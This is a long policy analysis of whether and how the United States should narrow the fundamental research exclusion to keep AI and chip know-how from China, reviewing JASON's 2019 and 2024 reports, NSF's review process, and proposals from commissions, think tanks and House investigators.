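JASON has about 50 members, all academics with expertise in national security, according to AERA's *NSF Releases Report on Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a notice from an association of education researchers. Government agencies pay for its studies. Members serve for a very long time. *JASON Report* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024), a slide presentation by members who worked on the second study, presents this as an advantage because the group remembers old problems and their solutions.

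For the 2019 study, JASON heard from officials at NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, from university leaders, and from the Association of American Universities. It also heard from intelligence and law enforcement agencies, whose representatives it did not name. None of the named briefers came from an AI company. JASON published its argument and recommendations but put details of specific security concerns in a short classified appendix, so outsiders can check its reasoning about openness more easily than its evidence about the threat.

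That evidence was patchy, and JASON wrote that the scale and scope of the problem "remain poorly defined". One study of co-authorship had found 188 scholars in the United States with undisclosed ties to foreign military institutions. Some JASON members had seen foreign scholars pass on sensitive information from their own research groups. Others had heard that student networks were advising applicants to leave AI off their visa forms. But some of what the security agencies called theft looked to JASON like ordinary sharing between a professor and a former postdoctoral researcher setting up a laboratory abroad. JASON still concluded that the threat was real and seemed to be getting worse.

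### Why JASON would not fence off a field

JASON began with the difficulty of drawing a boundary around a research field, and its first example was AI. Researchers use AI in biology, chemistry, physics, materials science, mechanical engineering and social science. An official who wanted to control "AI research" would have to decide whether that included the work of a chemist who trains a neural network to predict reactions. JASON saw the same difficulty in robotics and batteries.

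Even a good boundary would go out of date, because fields change quickly and people move between them. A student who trains in materials chemistry, for example, may take a job in AI because they can code and analyse data. JASON thought past research was a poor guide to which work would matter next.

Even if officials could define a field precisely, JASON expected restrictions to shrink the pool of people who could advance it. It gave the example of the Energy Department's laboratories, which share expensive equipment with outside researchers and supervise graduate students jointly with universities. Limiting who could take part would weaken the laboratories.

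Between 1995 and 2015, the number of full-time American graduate students in computer science rose from 8,627 to 12,539, while the number of international students rose from 7,883 to 45,970, or from just under half of the total to almost four fifths. About 80% of foreign doctoral students in science and engineering, and 83% of those from China, had definite plans to remain in the United States for work or further training. About 70% of foreign doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics stayed for at least ten years.

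These numbers show that American computer science depends on foreign students, but not how many would leave under a particular control. A rule that kept some Chinese nationals out of a few projects would presumably deter fewer people than a rule covering the whole subject, but JASON estimated neither effect. It did note that fewer science trainees were coming from China and staying, as pay in China improved and the United States became less welcoming. Newer evidence on this appears with the universities' case for openness.

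JASON then considered controlled unclassified information (CUI), an intermediate level of control for information that the government does not classify but that its holders must safeguard, such as tax records. President Obama established the current system in a 2010 order to replace a patchwork of agency labels. By 2019 it had 125 categories. None dealt directly with academic research, although two covered export controls.

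NSF could have sought a new category for an area such as machine learning. JASON objected that nobody can label a result before it is discovered. The category would therefore protect new results only if the government treated the whole area as "born controlled", keeping everything in it under control until it was reviewed and released. American law already treats nuclear weapons information much this way. JASON thought such a rule would severely hinder research intended for publication.

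JASON preferred the approach of NSDD-189, with "high walls" of classification around narrow areas and openness elsewhere. This approach assumes that officials can sometimes define an area narrowly enough to control it. If they can do so for classification, they can also do so for a milder control, as BIS did in 2020 with its entry for software that finds objects in satellite images. The boundary argument is therefore strong against a control on "AI research" but much weaker against a control on one technique. Against the narrower control, JASON needs its other argument, that the restriction would do more harm than it prevented.

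### Disclosure instead of control

JASON sorted the methods of foreign influence into rewards, deception, coercion and theft, and judged deception the most widespread. For example, a professor might run a second laboratory in China under a contract that forbids telling the American university about it. The Chinese side can then pressure the professor by threatening to reveal the arrangement.

JASON's main remedy was to require people to disclose such ties. Researchers would disclose all their foreign positions and funding, including the full contract for any talent programme. Foreign scholars would disclose their affiliations, their courses, and anything they had to report to a sponsor at home. Universities and NSF would presume that a failure to disclose was research misconduct, like faking data, and could dismiss the researcher or withhold grants.

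JASON also wanted researchers to answer a set of questions before they began a foreign collaboration. They included:

- Who is paying, and what does each side provide?
- Does anyone have to hide part of the arrangement from another participant?
- What must participants report to their home institutions?
- Who will control the release of the results?
- How can a participant leave?

For universities, JASON adapted a list of questions from MIT that also covers human rights, national security and the risk of *not* taking part. It opposed cutting the number of foreign students because it expected cuts to do more harm than good. It also said that universities should judge Chinese scholars by their own actions, not their government's.

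JASON argued that this package was safe to adopt even if the intelligence agencies were wrong and there was no substantial threat, because better disclosure would still make universities fairer and little research would suffer. That is a good argument for disclosure, but JASON did not consider how well disclosure would work if the threat were larger than the agencies believed.

Disclosure helps with ties that people hide, but it does nothing about a student who declares a Chinese government scholarship, does honest work and takes valuable know-how home. JASON mostly counted returning students as a benefit, because they remain colleagues and help to build trust between countries. The 2019 recommendations do not address the concern that the know-how itself is the problem.

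NSF agreed to the recommendations in March 2020 and appointed Rebecca Keiser to the new post of chief of research security strategy and policy. According to *NSF Responds to JASON Research Security Report* (Ambrose, 2020), NSF's inspector general already treated some undisclosed ties as misconduct but referred others to the Justice Department for possible civil or criminal action. NSF had recently suspended or ended grants in three such cases.

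NSF was less definite about NSDD-189. It noted that its governing board had reaffirmed the directive's principles in 2018, but added that some information might need protection for national, military or economic security. Kelvin Droegemeier, then head of the White House science office, told reporters that the administration had not decided whether to reaffirm or revise the directive.

### From fields to projects

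Congress reopened the question in 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act required NSF to identify research areas that might involve controlled unclassified or classified information. Congressional appropriators also wanted an annually updated list of openly published NSF research known or suspected to affect foreign military operations. NSF asked JASON for principles and procedures for drawing up such a list. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommended reviewing individual proposals instead.

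Kemp and colleagues told university administrators that the findings of the 2019 report were "still entirely relevant", but JASON's view of working with China had hardened. In 2019 its members had tried to give advice that would apply to any country. They now pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's programme for directing civilian research towards military needs, and to new Chinese limits on sending data abroad. In April 2023 a large Chinese academic database had cut off 1,600 institutions outside the mainland from some of its material. JASON concluded that these policies "may severely limit the benefits" of collaborating with research organisations in China.

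That is partly an argument about what Americans get back, so it could justify doing less joint work with Chinese institutions even where the research is harmless, though JASON did not recommend a ban. JASON expected China's economic and military progress to depend increasingly on its own research, in which case protecting American results could not keep the United States ahead without more investment and more scientists.

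The bigger change for the exclusion was that JASON accepted a middle category between open and classified research, which it compared to the Corson panel's "gray area". It separated two kinds of project:

- Research is "sensitive" if it could feasibly lead to a direct and predictable effect on national security in the future. NSF should reduce the risk with measures such as training, more frequent reports or better computer security. The exclusion still applies.
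- Research is "highly sensitive" if releasing information about it can already be shown to have a significant, direct and predictable effect. NSF may then restrict who takes part, or require approval before the researchers publish a paper, give a talk or post code. The exclusion no longer applies.

JASON expected very few NSF projects to be highly sensitive, and it still described the principles of NSDD-189 as valid. But the directive names classification as the way to control fundamental research, and JASON was now describing restrictions on unclassified research. These restrictions are compatible with the directive if a project stops being fundamental research once the university accepts them, as it does under the export rules. In that case, an agency could narrow the protection of NSDD-189 one grant at a time without changing the directive.

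Atomic clocks, an example that Kemp and colleagues used, illustrate the case for judging projects individually. A clock's fractional frequency error, $\Delta f/f$, is the error in its ticking rate as a share of that rate. One design might have a projected error of $10^{-19}$ but exist only as a concept. Another might have an error of $10^{-15}$, which is ten thousand times worse, but fit into one litre and have already operated in space. JASON's members considered the second clock potentially sensitive because armed forces could use it in satellites. A list that controlled clocks by their precision would restrict the first clock rather than the second.

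The Energy Department keeps a list for its national laboratories, which sorts topics into green, yellow and red. JASON thought this was feasible mainly because those laboratories have large security staffs, which NSF lacks. It also found that a researcher could describe some projects as either AI or robotics, and that extra controls might apply under only one label.

### How the 2024 test works

JASON relied heavily on technology readiness levels to judge projects. Agencies use this scale, which runs from 1 to 9, to describe how close an idea is to practical use. At level 1, researchers explore basic principles, and by levels 3 and 4 they are testing whether an application is feasible. JASON thought an idea's importance for national security could usually be demonstrated only around levels 5 and 6, when researchers test a working version under realistic conditions.

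Before that point, most planned applications fail or turn into something else. Physicists once hoped to make invisibility cloaks from materials with tiny engineered structures. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the same research helped engineers build antennas for 5G phones. JASON argued that closing off research too early can slow useful technologies and let bad ideas persist, because fewer outsiders can find the flaws.

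Even when a technology had a high readiness level, JASON wanted NSF to ask whether it really suited a military use and whether its civilian benefits outweighed the danger. For example, a better seismic monitor might reveal details of a country's weapons tests but also help people prepare for earthquakes. NSF should also consider whether the United States was ahead. JASON thought controls made most sense when the country had a clear lead, because in a close race they might slow American researchers more than their rivals. People who favour controls, by contrast, often cite a close race as the reason for them. JASON also allowed for rare cases in which early research was important enough to protect.

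The review would follow the life of a grant proposal:

1. The applicant says whether the project could affect national security. If so, the applicant describes its intended use, its readiness level at the start and finish, and any features that go beyond the open literature.
2. An NSF programme officer makes a separate assessment before other scientists review the proposal.
3. If the officer sees a possible problem, NSF staff with security expertise give advice. The usual managers still decide whether to fund the project.
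4. NSF, the applicant and the university agree on safeguards in proportion to the risk.
5. NSF writes any controls into the award. It can also decline the project or refer it to another agency, such as the Pentagon.

### Two invented AI proposals

Suppose one university group wants to develop a training method that lets language models learn from a tenth of the usual amount of text. It has a mathematical argument and some promising results on small models. Another group wants to improve software that lets small drones find and follow vehicles by camera after the drones lose radio contact and satellite navigation. It plans to use the software in search and rescue and has already tested it outdoors. Each group includes a doctoral student from China.

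| Question | Training method | Drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Language models of any kind | Search and rescue |
| Readiness level, start to finish | 2 to 3 | 5 to 7 |
| Military use | Possible, after much further work | Direct, because the software could guide a weapon |
| Features beyond the open literature | Uncertain until someone tests it on large models | Runs on a cheap chip inside the drone |
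| American lead | Hard to judge | Depends on what foreign groups have published |
| Likely result | Not sensitive | Sensitive or highly sensitive |

NSF's response to the drone project could depend on how the software compares with published work. If foreign groups have already published software that is just as good, controls would achieve little. NSF might ask for security training and more frequent reports, and the Chinese student could continue. If the software is far better than anything in print, NSF might insist on approving each paper, and the group would then lose the exclusion. Because the Commerce Control List covers some drone technology, the university might need a licence before the student could see the work. Kemp and colleagues advised NSF to preserve the exclusion if at all possible and to bring in another agency if a project needed controls.

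The training method would probably pass without any safeguards, although it might matter more in the end. If it worked on large models, it would help every developer short of good training text, including Chinese companies and military laboratories. But nobody could show this from the proposal, and the effect on national security would be neither direct nor predictable.

Supporters of openness can reasonably say this is the right result. NSF sees many proposals for better training methods, most will come to little, and restricting all of them would do a lot of damage. But the test lets through the general methods that most worry supporters of a narrower exclusion. JASON's definition of "sensitive" is also loose enough for two officers to disagree. One officer could say the training method might "feasibly" affect national security, but could say the same about much of machine learning.

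Readiness levels fit AI software less well than they fit clocks or antennas. JASON reasoned that moving an idea from the laboratory to practical use takes a lot of money, which creates a natural barrier. But a new training method might need only a small change to existing code and access to a large cluster of chips, which leading companies already have, so they could adopt it within months of reading the paper. JASON's suggestion to review projects every three to five years, about the length of an NSF grant, could therefore be too slow.

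### What controls would cost

The 2024 study roughly estimates what CUI protection might cost a university. NSF gave JASON figures for the University of Oklahoma, which had spent about $2 million on a warehouse-type building for CUI experiments and $7 million on an office building secure enough for classified work. Construction is 10–20% of a building's lifetime cost, so JASON put the two buildings at $1–2 million a year. Four security and compliance staff would cost another $1 million. JASON concluded that security could add $1–3 million a year to a research programme that cost $1–3 million, roughly doubling its cost.

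This probably overstates the cost of CUI alone. The more expensive building met the standard for classified work, and a university can share buildings and staff among several projects. For an AI group that works mainly on computers, the larger burden may be the 110 computer security requirements that come with CUI. But a small university could struggle to meet those, and JASON warned that some institutions would refuse the money. The United States would then have fewer groups working in the fields it most wanted to protect.

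Students would also lose, because they could not freely discuss their work or present it to other scientists. JASON added that the controls would probably not stop a determined rival of China's size. That is plausible, but controls can still be useful if they delay a rival or make copying more expensive, and JASON did not try to estimate the value of a delay.

CUI was also a poor legal tool. Its rules bind a university only through a contract, and NSF usually lets researchers keep the rights to their discoveries. JASON, which disclaimed any legal expertise, doubted that the government could use an executive order to control information that a private researcher creates and owns. It also noted that the basic form of CUI may be shared with foreign organisations. JASON preferred that any necessary restrictions go into individual awards, which NSF could change as the research changed.

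### NSF's review process

Zhang (2024) reported in *Getting to ‘Yes’* that NSF told Congress a list of sensitive research areas could be counterproductive. In June 2024, NSF announced a review process instead. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) sets out three checks. Staff look for worrying foreign appointments and funding, and for ties researchers failed to disclose. A team of five or six people then reviews those findings and considers whether the research has foreseeable national security applications. If the team finds enough risk, NSF works out safeguards with the university.

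The first two checks resemble JASON's advice from 2019, and the third resembles its advice from 2024. JASON wanted officers to look for sensitive projects before peer review, but NSF decided to do it afterwards. This saves work because NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000, though outside reviewers will already have read any sensitive proposal by then.

NSF began with quantum research in the 2025 fiscal year. Keiser said that AI could follow if the trial went well, but that her office was "very nervous" about reviewing every NSF grant this way. She told NSF's news service that the country could not keep its scientific lead if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk".

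Zhang also reported an objection from Droegemeier, who had by then left the White House. Droegemeier expected applicants to word their proposals to avoid a security review. The worrying parts might then appear only in annual reports, which NSF examines less closely. This is easy to do in AI. The drone group, for example, could describe its project as general computer vision research. Keiser replied that programme officers were increasingly contacting her office about possible problems, most of which turned out to be harmless or easy to fix.

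In July 2025 NSF announced further rules, including compulsory research security training and a yearly declaration about foreign talent programmes. Its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, part of a wider set of funding bans, has since gone beyond JASON's advice.

### Advice for a funder of universities

Both studies advise NSF, a grant-making agency, which limits their use for frontier AI. A company that pays for its own research sends NSF no proposal for a programme officer to assess. Even on campus, a condition in an NSF award covers only the work that NSF funds. JASON observed that CUI rules in a contract would not apply to identical work in the same laboratory funded by a non-profit organisation.

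The 2019 study also came three years before ChatGPT, when universities led more of AI research. In 2024 JASON listed commercial AI and large language models among the things that had changed, but its recommendations still dealt with proposals to NSF. JASON also set economic security aside and considered only national defence, so its test does not cover whether a result would help Chinese companies compete.

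JASON's argument about boundaries applies to companies too, because a definition of "AI research" is no easier to write for companies than for universities. Its argument about the benefits of open discussion is weaker for them, because companies already keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

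## What commissions and think tanks have proposed

Few of the best-known proposals for keeping China from getting American AI would change the fundamental research exclusion. Two national commissions instead asked for visa checks, fuller disclosure and tighter chip controls. Gladstone AI, a small American company, suggested that a new agency might block some research papers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, did ask BIS, in a single line, to tighten the definition of fundamental research.

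### Visa checks instead of a new definition

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as its chair. *Technology Protection*, a chapter of the commission's March 2021 final report, describes how hard it is for the government to keep sensitive technology from rivals without stifling the American research it wants to defend. AI makes this harder because many of the components that matter most to national security are also ordinary commercial products.

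The commission thought the threat from China was serious. It cited an official estimate that Chinese theft of American technology costs $300–600 billion a year. But that figure includes espionage, evasion of export controls and business deals, so it can't be used to estimate how much China gains from open university research.

The commission's exact recommendations are in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021). The main ones on research were:

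- The president should order a special review of visa applications from graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to the military or intelligence services of designated countries. Applicants who deliberately hid such ties would be unable to enter.
- The Director of National Intelligence should build a public database of institutions with a history of improper technology transfer, theft or cyber espionage, with a right of appeal.
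- Congress should make recruiters for foreign talent programmes register as foreign agents.
- Agencies should use a standard, machine-readable grant application, which would make fraud easier to find.
- Agencies should help the researchers they fund to protect their data, and expect them to show that they follow good security practice.

None of these proposals would alter section 734.8. The visa review comes closest to barring certain partners, but it would apply to people entering the country, whatever they planned to study. It was meant to update a 2020 proclamation that automatically suspended visas for some Chinese students and researchers. NSCAI wanted officials to judge each case individually instead, and to cover more countries.

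NSCAI explicitly supported openness. It asked the State Department to promote the principles of NSDD-189 abroad, and it rejected the idea that the United States had to cut most research ties with China. The commission noted that 85–90% of Chinese students who earn doctorates at American universities stay in the country.

It also thought export controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, because the algorithms were widely available and in commercial use. Like CSET a year earlier, it preferred controls on the machines that make advanced chips. The *Blueprint for Action* includes a draft executive order with a three-part test for any new export control:

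1. The control must target a choke point, where it would hurt a rival's military capabilities more than American industry.
2. It must have a clear strategic aim and take account of how long the rival would need to develop a substitute, and at what cost.
3. Allies that can produce the same technology must join in.

A narrower exclusion for AI would have trouble passing this test. Groups in many countries work on the same problems, so university AI research in the United States isn't a choke point. For the restriction to work, Britain, Canada and others would need to restrict their own universities too. The second part is harder to judge because nobody knows how long a Chinese group would take to rediscover an unpublished method.

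NSCAI's description of AI methods as widely available was reasonable in 2021, but leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret. Controlling those methods might have some effect, though the exclusion doesn't cover them anyway.

The visa review has a different weakness because it would sort applicants by institution. NSCAI itself warned that Chinese military laboratories use harmless-sounding names. A good database would help identify those laboratories, but not a student from an ordinary university who joins a weapons programme after going home.

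### The US-China commission's focus on chips

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how trade with China affects national security. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 recommendations. None of the public ones would change the definition of fundamental research or the deemed export rules. One recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerns research.

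The commission's main complaint was that China evades existing controls. It wanted Congress to merge BIS with the offices that handle sanctions and other controls, and to make BIS track advanced chips after their sale. It also wanted BIS to adopt a policy of denial where it now presumes that it will deny a licence for China. If a university's research ever lost the exclusion and fell under such a rule, this change would reduce the university's chance of getting a licence.

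The commission also proposed that customers in countries such as China should rent the most powerful chips through cloud services instead of buying them. A cloud provider can check who its customers are and cut them off, whereas a seller may lose track of a chip after it ships. But a Chinese company that wants to train a model mainly needs computing time, which it can get by renting. BIS took the opposite approach in its data-centre rule of November 2026.

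In one recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called on the Commerce Department to expand export controls on advanced autonomous technologies, including humanoid robots, industrial automation and drones. A new entry on the control list could cover a robot maker's unpublished designs, but the fundamental research exclusion would still free the results of a university group that planned to publish. Another recommendation would make it harder for Chinese investors to buy into companies that could give them access to American expertise and production methods. It addresses know-how gained through investment rather than through laboratory research.

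In 2024, the commission asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that equals or exceeds people at every mental task. The government could classify that work without changing the exclusion, since classification is already the way to control research under NSDD-189.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's ambitions in AI, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that it makes 30 recommendations. The commission was worried about Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It wanted these models to undergo independent security assessments and receive time-limited approval before Americans use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data.

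It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The measures Radio Free Asia describes apply to Chinese models entering the United States and to exports of American chips, and none of them restricts American research.

### Chinese postdocs and Chinese money

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposes limiting postdoctoral posts for Chinese nationals at universities and federally funded research centres, and banning Chinese funding of American research universities. Both measures restrict who can work on or fund research. They would apply regardless of whether a project qualified as fundamental research or its subject was on a control list.

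The case for limiting postdoctoral posts is that postdocs learn more from years of skilled work in a research group than any paper conveys. But according to NSCAI's figures, most Chinese scientists with American doctorates stay in the United States. A limit based on nationality would turn away many people who would have kept working for American universities and companies, in order to stop a smaller number from leaving with what they had learned.

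A funding ban would affect fewer people and be easier to enforce, because universities know who pays them, at least for direct contracts. Its weakness is that it would apply regardless of subject, so a Chinese grant for research on crop disease would be as unlawful as one for chip design.

Jeffrey Stoff, founder of the Center for Research Security and Integrity, took an approach closer to NSCAI's in a 2023 study of German universities. Stoff argued that democracies should set red lines for research with China, especially with institutions that work for its military. This approach would not affect most Chinese students, but it depends on governments knowing which institutions to name.

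### A ban on weights, and perhaps on some papers

Gladstone AI's *Defense in Depth* (2024) is an action plan that the State Department commissioned but did not endorse. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall wrote it after interviews with more than 200 people, including officials and employees of leading AI companies. They wanted Congress to create a new AI agency and to outlaw training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power.

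Gladstone urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful AI models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders, Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine. It suggested more tentatively that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes AI algorithms more efficient, though it conceded that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

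Blocking papers would be prepublication review with a government veto. A ban on publishing weights fits none of the four kinds of narrowing, because it would apply inside the United States as well as to exports. It would also cover published weights, which BIS's 2025 entry left out. Both measures would probably need a new statute, since the EAR generally stop applying to technology once someone publishes it.

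Gladstone's interest in efficiency papers came from its reliance on computing power as the thing to regulate. If a model needs $C_0$ operations to train today and algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, then after $t$ years the same capability needs only

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

Suppose $g$, the factor by which better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model each year, is 3. A model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ in four years, because $3^4 = 81$. A law that restricted training runs above $10^{25}$ operations would cover the first run but not the second. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then be regulating more and more ordinary companies and universities. Slowing the spread of better algorithms would keep the threshold effective for longer.

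This is a good account of why thresholds fail, but an American ban on papers would do little to solve the problem if researchers elsewhere continued to publish. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described many of its methods for training models cheaply in a public report in December 2024. American law could not have stopped that report, but it could have stopped American researchers from publishing improvements to the same methods, including researchers at universities that can't afford large training runs and have the most to gain from cheaper ones.

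The ban on weights has the same problem. An American ban could not keep powerful weights off the internet, because Chinese developers release them too, and the USCC itself worries about Americans using those models. A ban might still delay the release of the very best models, as long as American companies were ahead and nobody stole the weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is about theft. It describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and five levels of security against them, the highest of which is meant to defend against the most capable governments. Companies can adopt such measures without anyone reviewing a research paper. Work at the Center for a New American Security has also concentrated on enforcement. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote there in 2025 about how to stop chip smuggling.

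### Heritage's line on fundamental research

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation published *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy book of Project 2025, its plan for the next conservative president. *A Roadmap for Export Controls?* (National Law Review, 2025), by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, lists nine changes that the book's chapter on the Commerce Department would make to the EAR. One would narrow the definition of fundamental research, though Heritage offered no legal text. It proposed the change because it thought authoritarian governments were taking advantage of open American universities by funding projects, sending students and researchers, and recruiting staff.

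According to the National Law Review, James Rockas and Robert Burkett helped write the chapter. By April 2025 they were deputy under secretary and chief of staff at BIS, which is partly why the line attracted attention. The lawyers had no doubt that the administration would look for ways to restrict the exclusion, but BIS does not appear to have changed the definition in the following 20 months.

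As Heritage noted, the exclusion in Section 734.8 depends on freedom to publish, not on who funds the work or takes part in it. A foreign government can therefore fund a project or send students to it, and see the results months before other governments, without the project losing the exclusion.

Still, a definition of research is a poor way to address at least one of Heritage's three concerns, the recruitment of American professors by Chinese talent programmes. The main issue there is whether the professor discloses the job and keeps to the terms of any grant. Changing the status of the professor's research would not prevent the recruitment, and it could put the professor's students under export rules even though they had done nothing wrong.

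Two other items on the list would increase the effect of a narrower definition. Heritage wanted tighter deemed export rules for people from "countries of concern". BIS could do this by copying ITAR, which counts every citizenship a person has ever held. The EAR treats an engineer who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen as Canadian, but the stricter rule would also count the engineer as Chinese. The change would affect companies immediately, but it would affect universities mainly through manuals and other controlled inputs unless BIS also narrowed the exclusion.

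Heritage also wanted to move China and Russia into stricter country groups, naming groups D and E. Both countries are already in group D, so only a move to group E, which includes Iran and North Korea, would be new. If BIS then applied the kind of embargo rules it uses for Iran and North Korea, sending technology to China could require a licence even if the technology is not on the control list. Unpublished AI research that had lost the exclusion could then no longer mostly be sent there without a licence.

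Another item would "improve" the rules on published information. The National Law Review suggests that BIS might require government approval before publication, or make exceptions to what counts as published. Requiring approval would be compulsory prepublication review, which would raise First Amendment problems.

### Three ways to draft it

BIS would first have to decide which governments are "authoritarian". It already has a list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China and Russia but leaves out some authoritarian partners of the United States, such as Saudi Arabia. The harder decision is whether the new definition should depend on the funder, the researcher or the subject.

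A draft rule based on the funder might deny the exclusion to any project that takes money from an organisation controlled by a listed government. Unlike ITIF's ban, it would still let universities accept the money. Its effect would depend largely on what BIS counted as funding. Most laboratories would notice no difference if only research contracts counted, but if scholarships did too, one doctoral student with a Chinese government stipend could make a project funded by an American agency lose the exclusion.

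According to the National Law Review, US agencies that sponsor research could limit access to it by nationality, or make universities give up the exclusion in their funding agreements. This would need little change to the EAR, because researchers who accept such limits already risk losing the exclusion. It would also let an agency decide which individual projects to restrict, as JASON recommended in 2024. But it would not cover research that companies, charities or the universities themselves fund.

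A rule based on who the researcher is would keep the exclusion for the project but withhold it from certain people. The National Law Review suggests withholding it from foreigners affiliated with particular universities, or from all nationals of particular countries. The affiliation rule is narrower, though BIS would have to decide whether a degree from ten years ago counts. A nationality rule is easier to apply but would affect many people with no connection to the Chinese state.

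Either version would be awkward in practice. A professor might need a licence to tell a Chinese student what is wrong with the student's own idea for a new way to etch a chip, even though anyone, including the student, could read that explanation once the group posted its paper.

A draft based on subject matter might say that research on methods for training large AI models is not fundamental. It would apply to every funder and every member of the team, and it would face JASON's objection that nobody can draw a stable boundary around AI. BIS could try a computing-power threshold, but university groups usually test new methods on small models, so a threshold low enough to include them would also cover much routine work.

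BIS would need good technical advice to write such a definition. NSCAI found that Commerce lacked technical staff, and that its committee of about 20 outside experts on emerging technology had not met between June 2018 and May 2020.

To compare the drafts, suppose a university group is developing a chip-making process that matches an entry on the control list. An NSF grant pays for the work, and the group intends to publish everything. Its members include a Chinese postdoc who still has a post at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, and a Chinese doctoral student from an unlisted university who has a Chinese government scholarship. At present both can discuss the new process freely.

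| Draft | Whose access might need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Funder, counting research contracts only | Nobody's | Sponsors can pay through gifts or intermediaries |
| Funder, counting scholarships too | Both, and perhaps that of other foreign members | One stipend affects the whole group |
| Researcher, by affiliation | The postdoc's | People can hide or drop an affiliation |
| Researcher, by nationality | Both | Includes people with no tie to the Chinese state |
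| Subject, AI training methods only | Nobody's | Leaves chip research as it is |
| Subject, chip-making | Both, and perhaps that of other foreign members | Affects every group in the field |

If the same people were developing a method for training language models, they could probably keep working together under any of these drafts. The method might lose the exclusion, but without a control list entry for it, the professor would not normally need a licence to discuss it with the others. The clearest change would be for colleagues at the institute in Harbin. Its Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR, so the group would need a licence to send them unpublished drafts, which it can now send freely.

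Even that control would end when the group published. AI researchers often post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and a group that wanted to avoid the new rule could post even earlier. BIS would then control only what the group had not yet written down or had left out of the paper. Heritage's line would have much effect on AI only if that unpublished material were valuable.

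## The House investigations and the argument from know-how

Republican investigators in the House of Representatives have made the most developed case that unpublished research is valuable. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), by the majority staff of the House Select Committee on China and the House education committee, argued that federally funded researchers were helping China's armed forces. The Select Committee followed it in 2025 with reports on research funded by the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

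The staff think NSDD-189 is the right policy for most fields, but they object to applying it to "dual-use, critical, and emerging technologies", which include AI.

### Learning by taking part

The usual defence of the exclusion is that there is little point in restricting work that everyone will soon be able to read. The House staff reply that breakthroughs often come from know-how that published papers leave out. Government funding pays for that know-how as well as for the published results.

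*Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on China's September 2025 report on the Pentagon, lists what a research partner gains, including hands-on laboratory work, raw data, unpublished findings and conversations with leading experts. A Chinese collaborator can ask targeted questions, adjust similar work at home and see early where a field is heading. An earlier report, described by the South China Morning Post, found that export controls miss most of the technical data China acquires through programmes for its researchers in America, because much of it is fundamental research or general expertise such as laboratory design.

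The committee's clearest illustration comes from Duke University, where an Air Force-funded laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves in 2006. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the group to collaborate with a laboratory in China, and allegedly passed proprietary research to China without Duke's knowledge. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of related materials for stealth. Someone who had worked on the cloak could have taken home far more than the papers contained. But the exclusion does not cover proprietary research, so the case supports better enforcement at least as much as a narrower exclusion.

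The staff also think the exclusion undermines the Entity List. Tianjin University is on the list, so an American company may need a licence to send it an unpublished method. But an American professor can use federal money to develop a better method with Tianjin's researchers, as long as the group is free to publish. In the staff's view, this gives a blacklisted university respectability and helps it build the technology the government is trying to keep from it.

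This inconsistency is real, but its importance depends on the value of know-how. If Tianjin's researchers learned only what later appeared in the paper, they gained a head start of a few months. If they learned much more by taking part, the exclusion allowed them to gain knowledge they could not have got from the paper. BIS could remove the inconsistency without defining AI research, by requiring a licence to share unpublished results with listed organisations.

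The staff also complain that China takes from an open system while closing its own. Chinese visitors can use American libraries and the open internet, while Americans in China face visa restrictions and censorship. The staff cite a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, in which 26% said they had been unable to access archives and nearly one in ten said the authorities had questioned them.

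Closed archives matter more to historians than to computer scientists. Chinese AI developers have published many of their methods and released the weights of powerful models, so Americans do get something back. The House Select Committee on China sees a danger there too, as the title of its *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows. Even where access is unequal, restricting American laboratories would not open Chinese ones unless Beijing wanted the restrictions lifted enough to bargain.

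### Counting joint papers

The staff searched for papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged Pentagon or intelligence funding and had coauthors at Chinese institutions. They found 8,829 with Pentagon funding and 185 with intelligence funding. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon papers had coauthors in what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. The annual number had fallen since its peak in 2018, but the staff expected more than 500 in 2024.

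The staff sorted the Pentagon papers into 16 fields. AI and autonomy accounted for 695, or about 8%, well behind advanced materials with 2,194 and biology with 1,759. Hypersonics, directed energy, and nuclear and high-energy physics, which the staff considered directly relevant to weapons, together accounted for 121. The 16 counts add up to 8,829, the total number of papers, so the staff assigned every paper to a "strategic" technology. This makes their conclusion that the vast majority of the papers concerned sensitive technology less informative than it sounds.

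"Defence research base" is a broad term too. It covers military academies and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities under the ministry that oversees China's defence industry. It also covers about 60 universities that a state defence agency helps to supervise, including Tsinghua and Peking, two of the country's leading centres of AI research. A paper on image recognition co-written with a Tsinghua professor would count even if the professor had never done military work.

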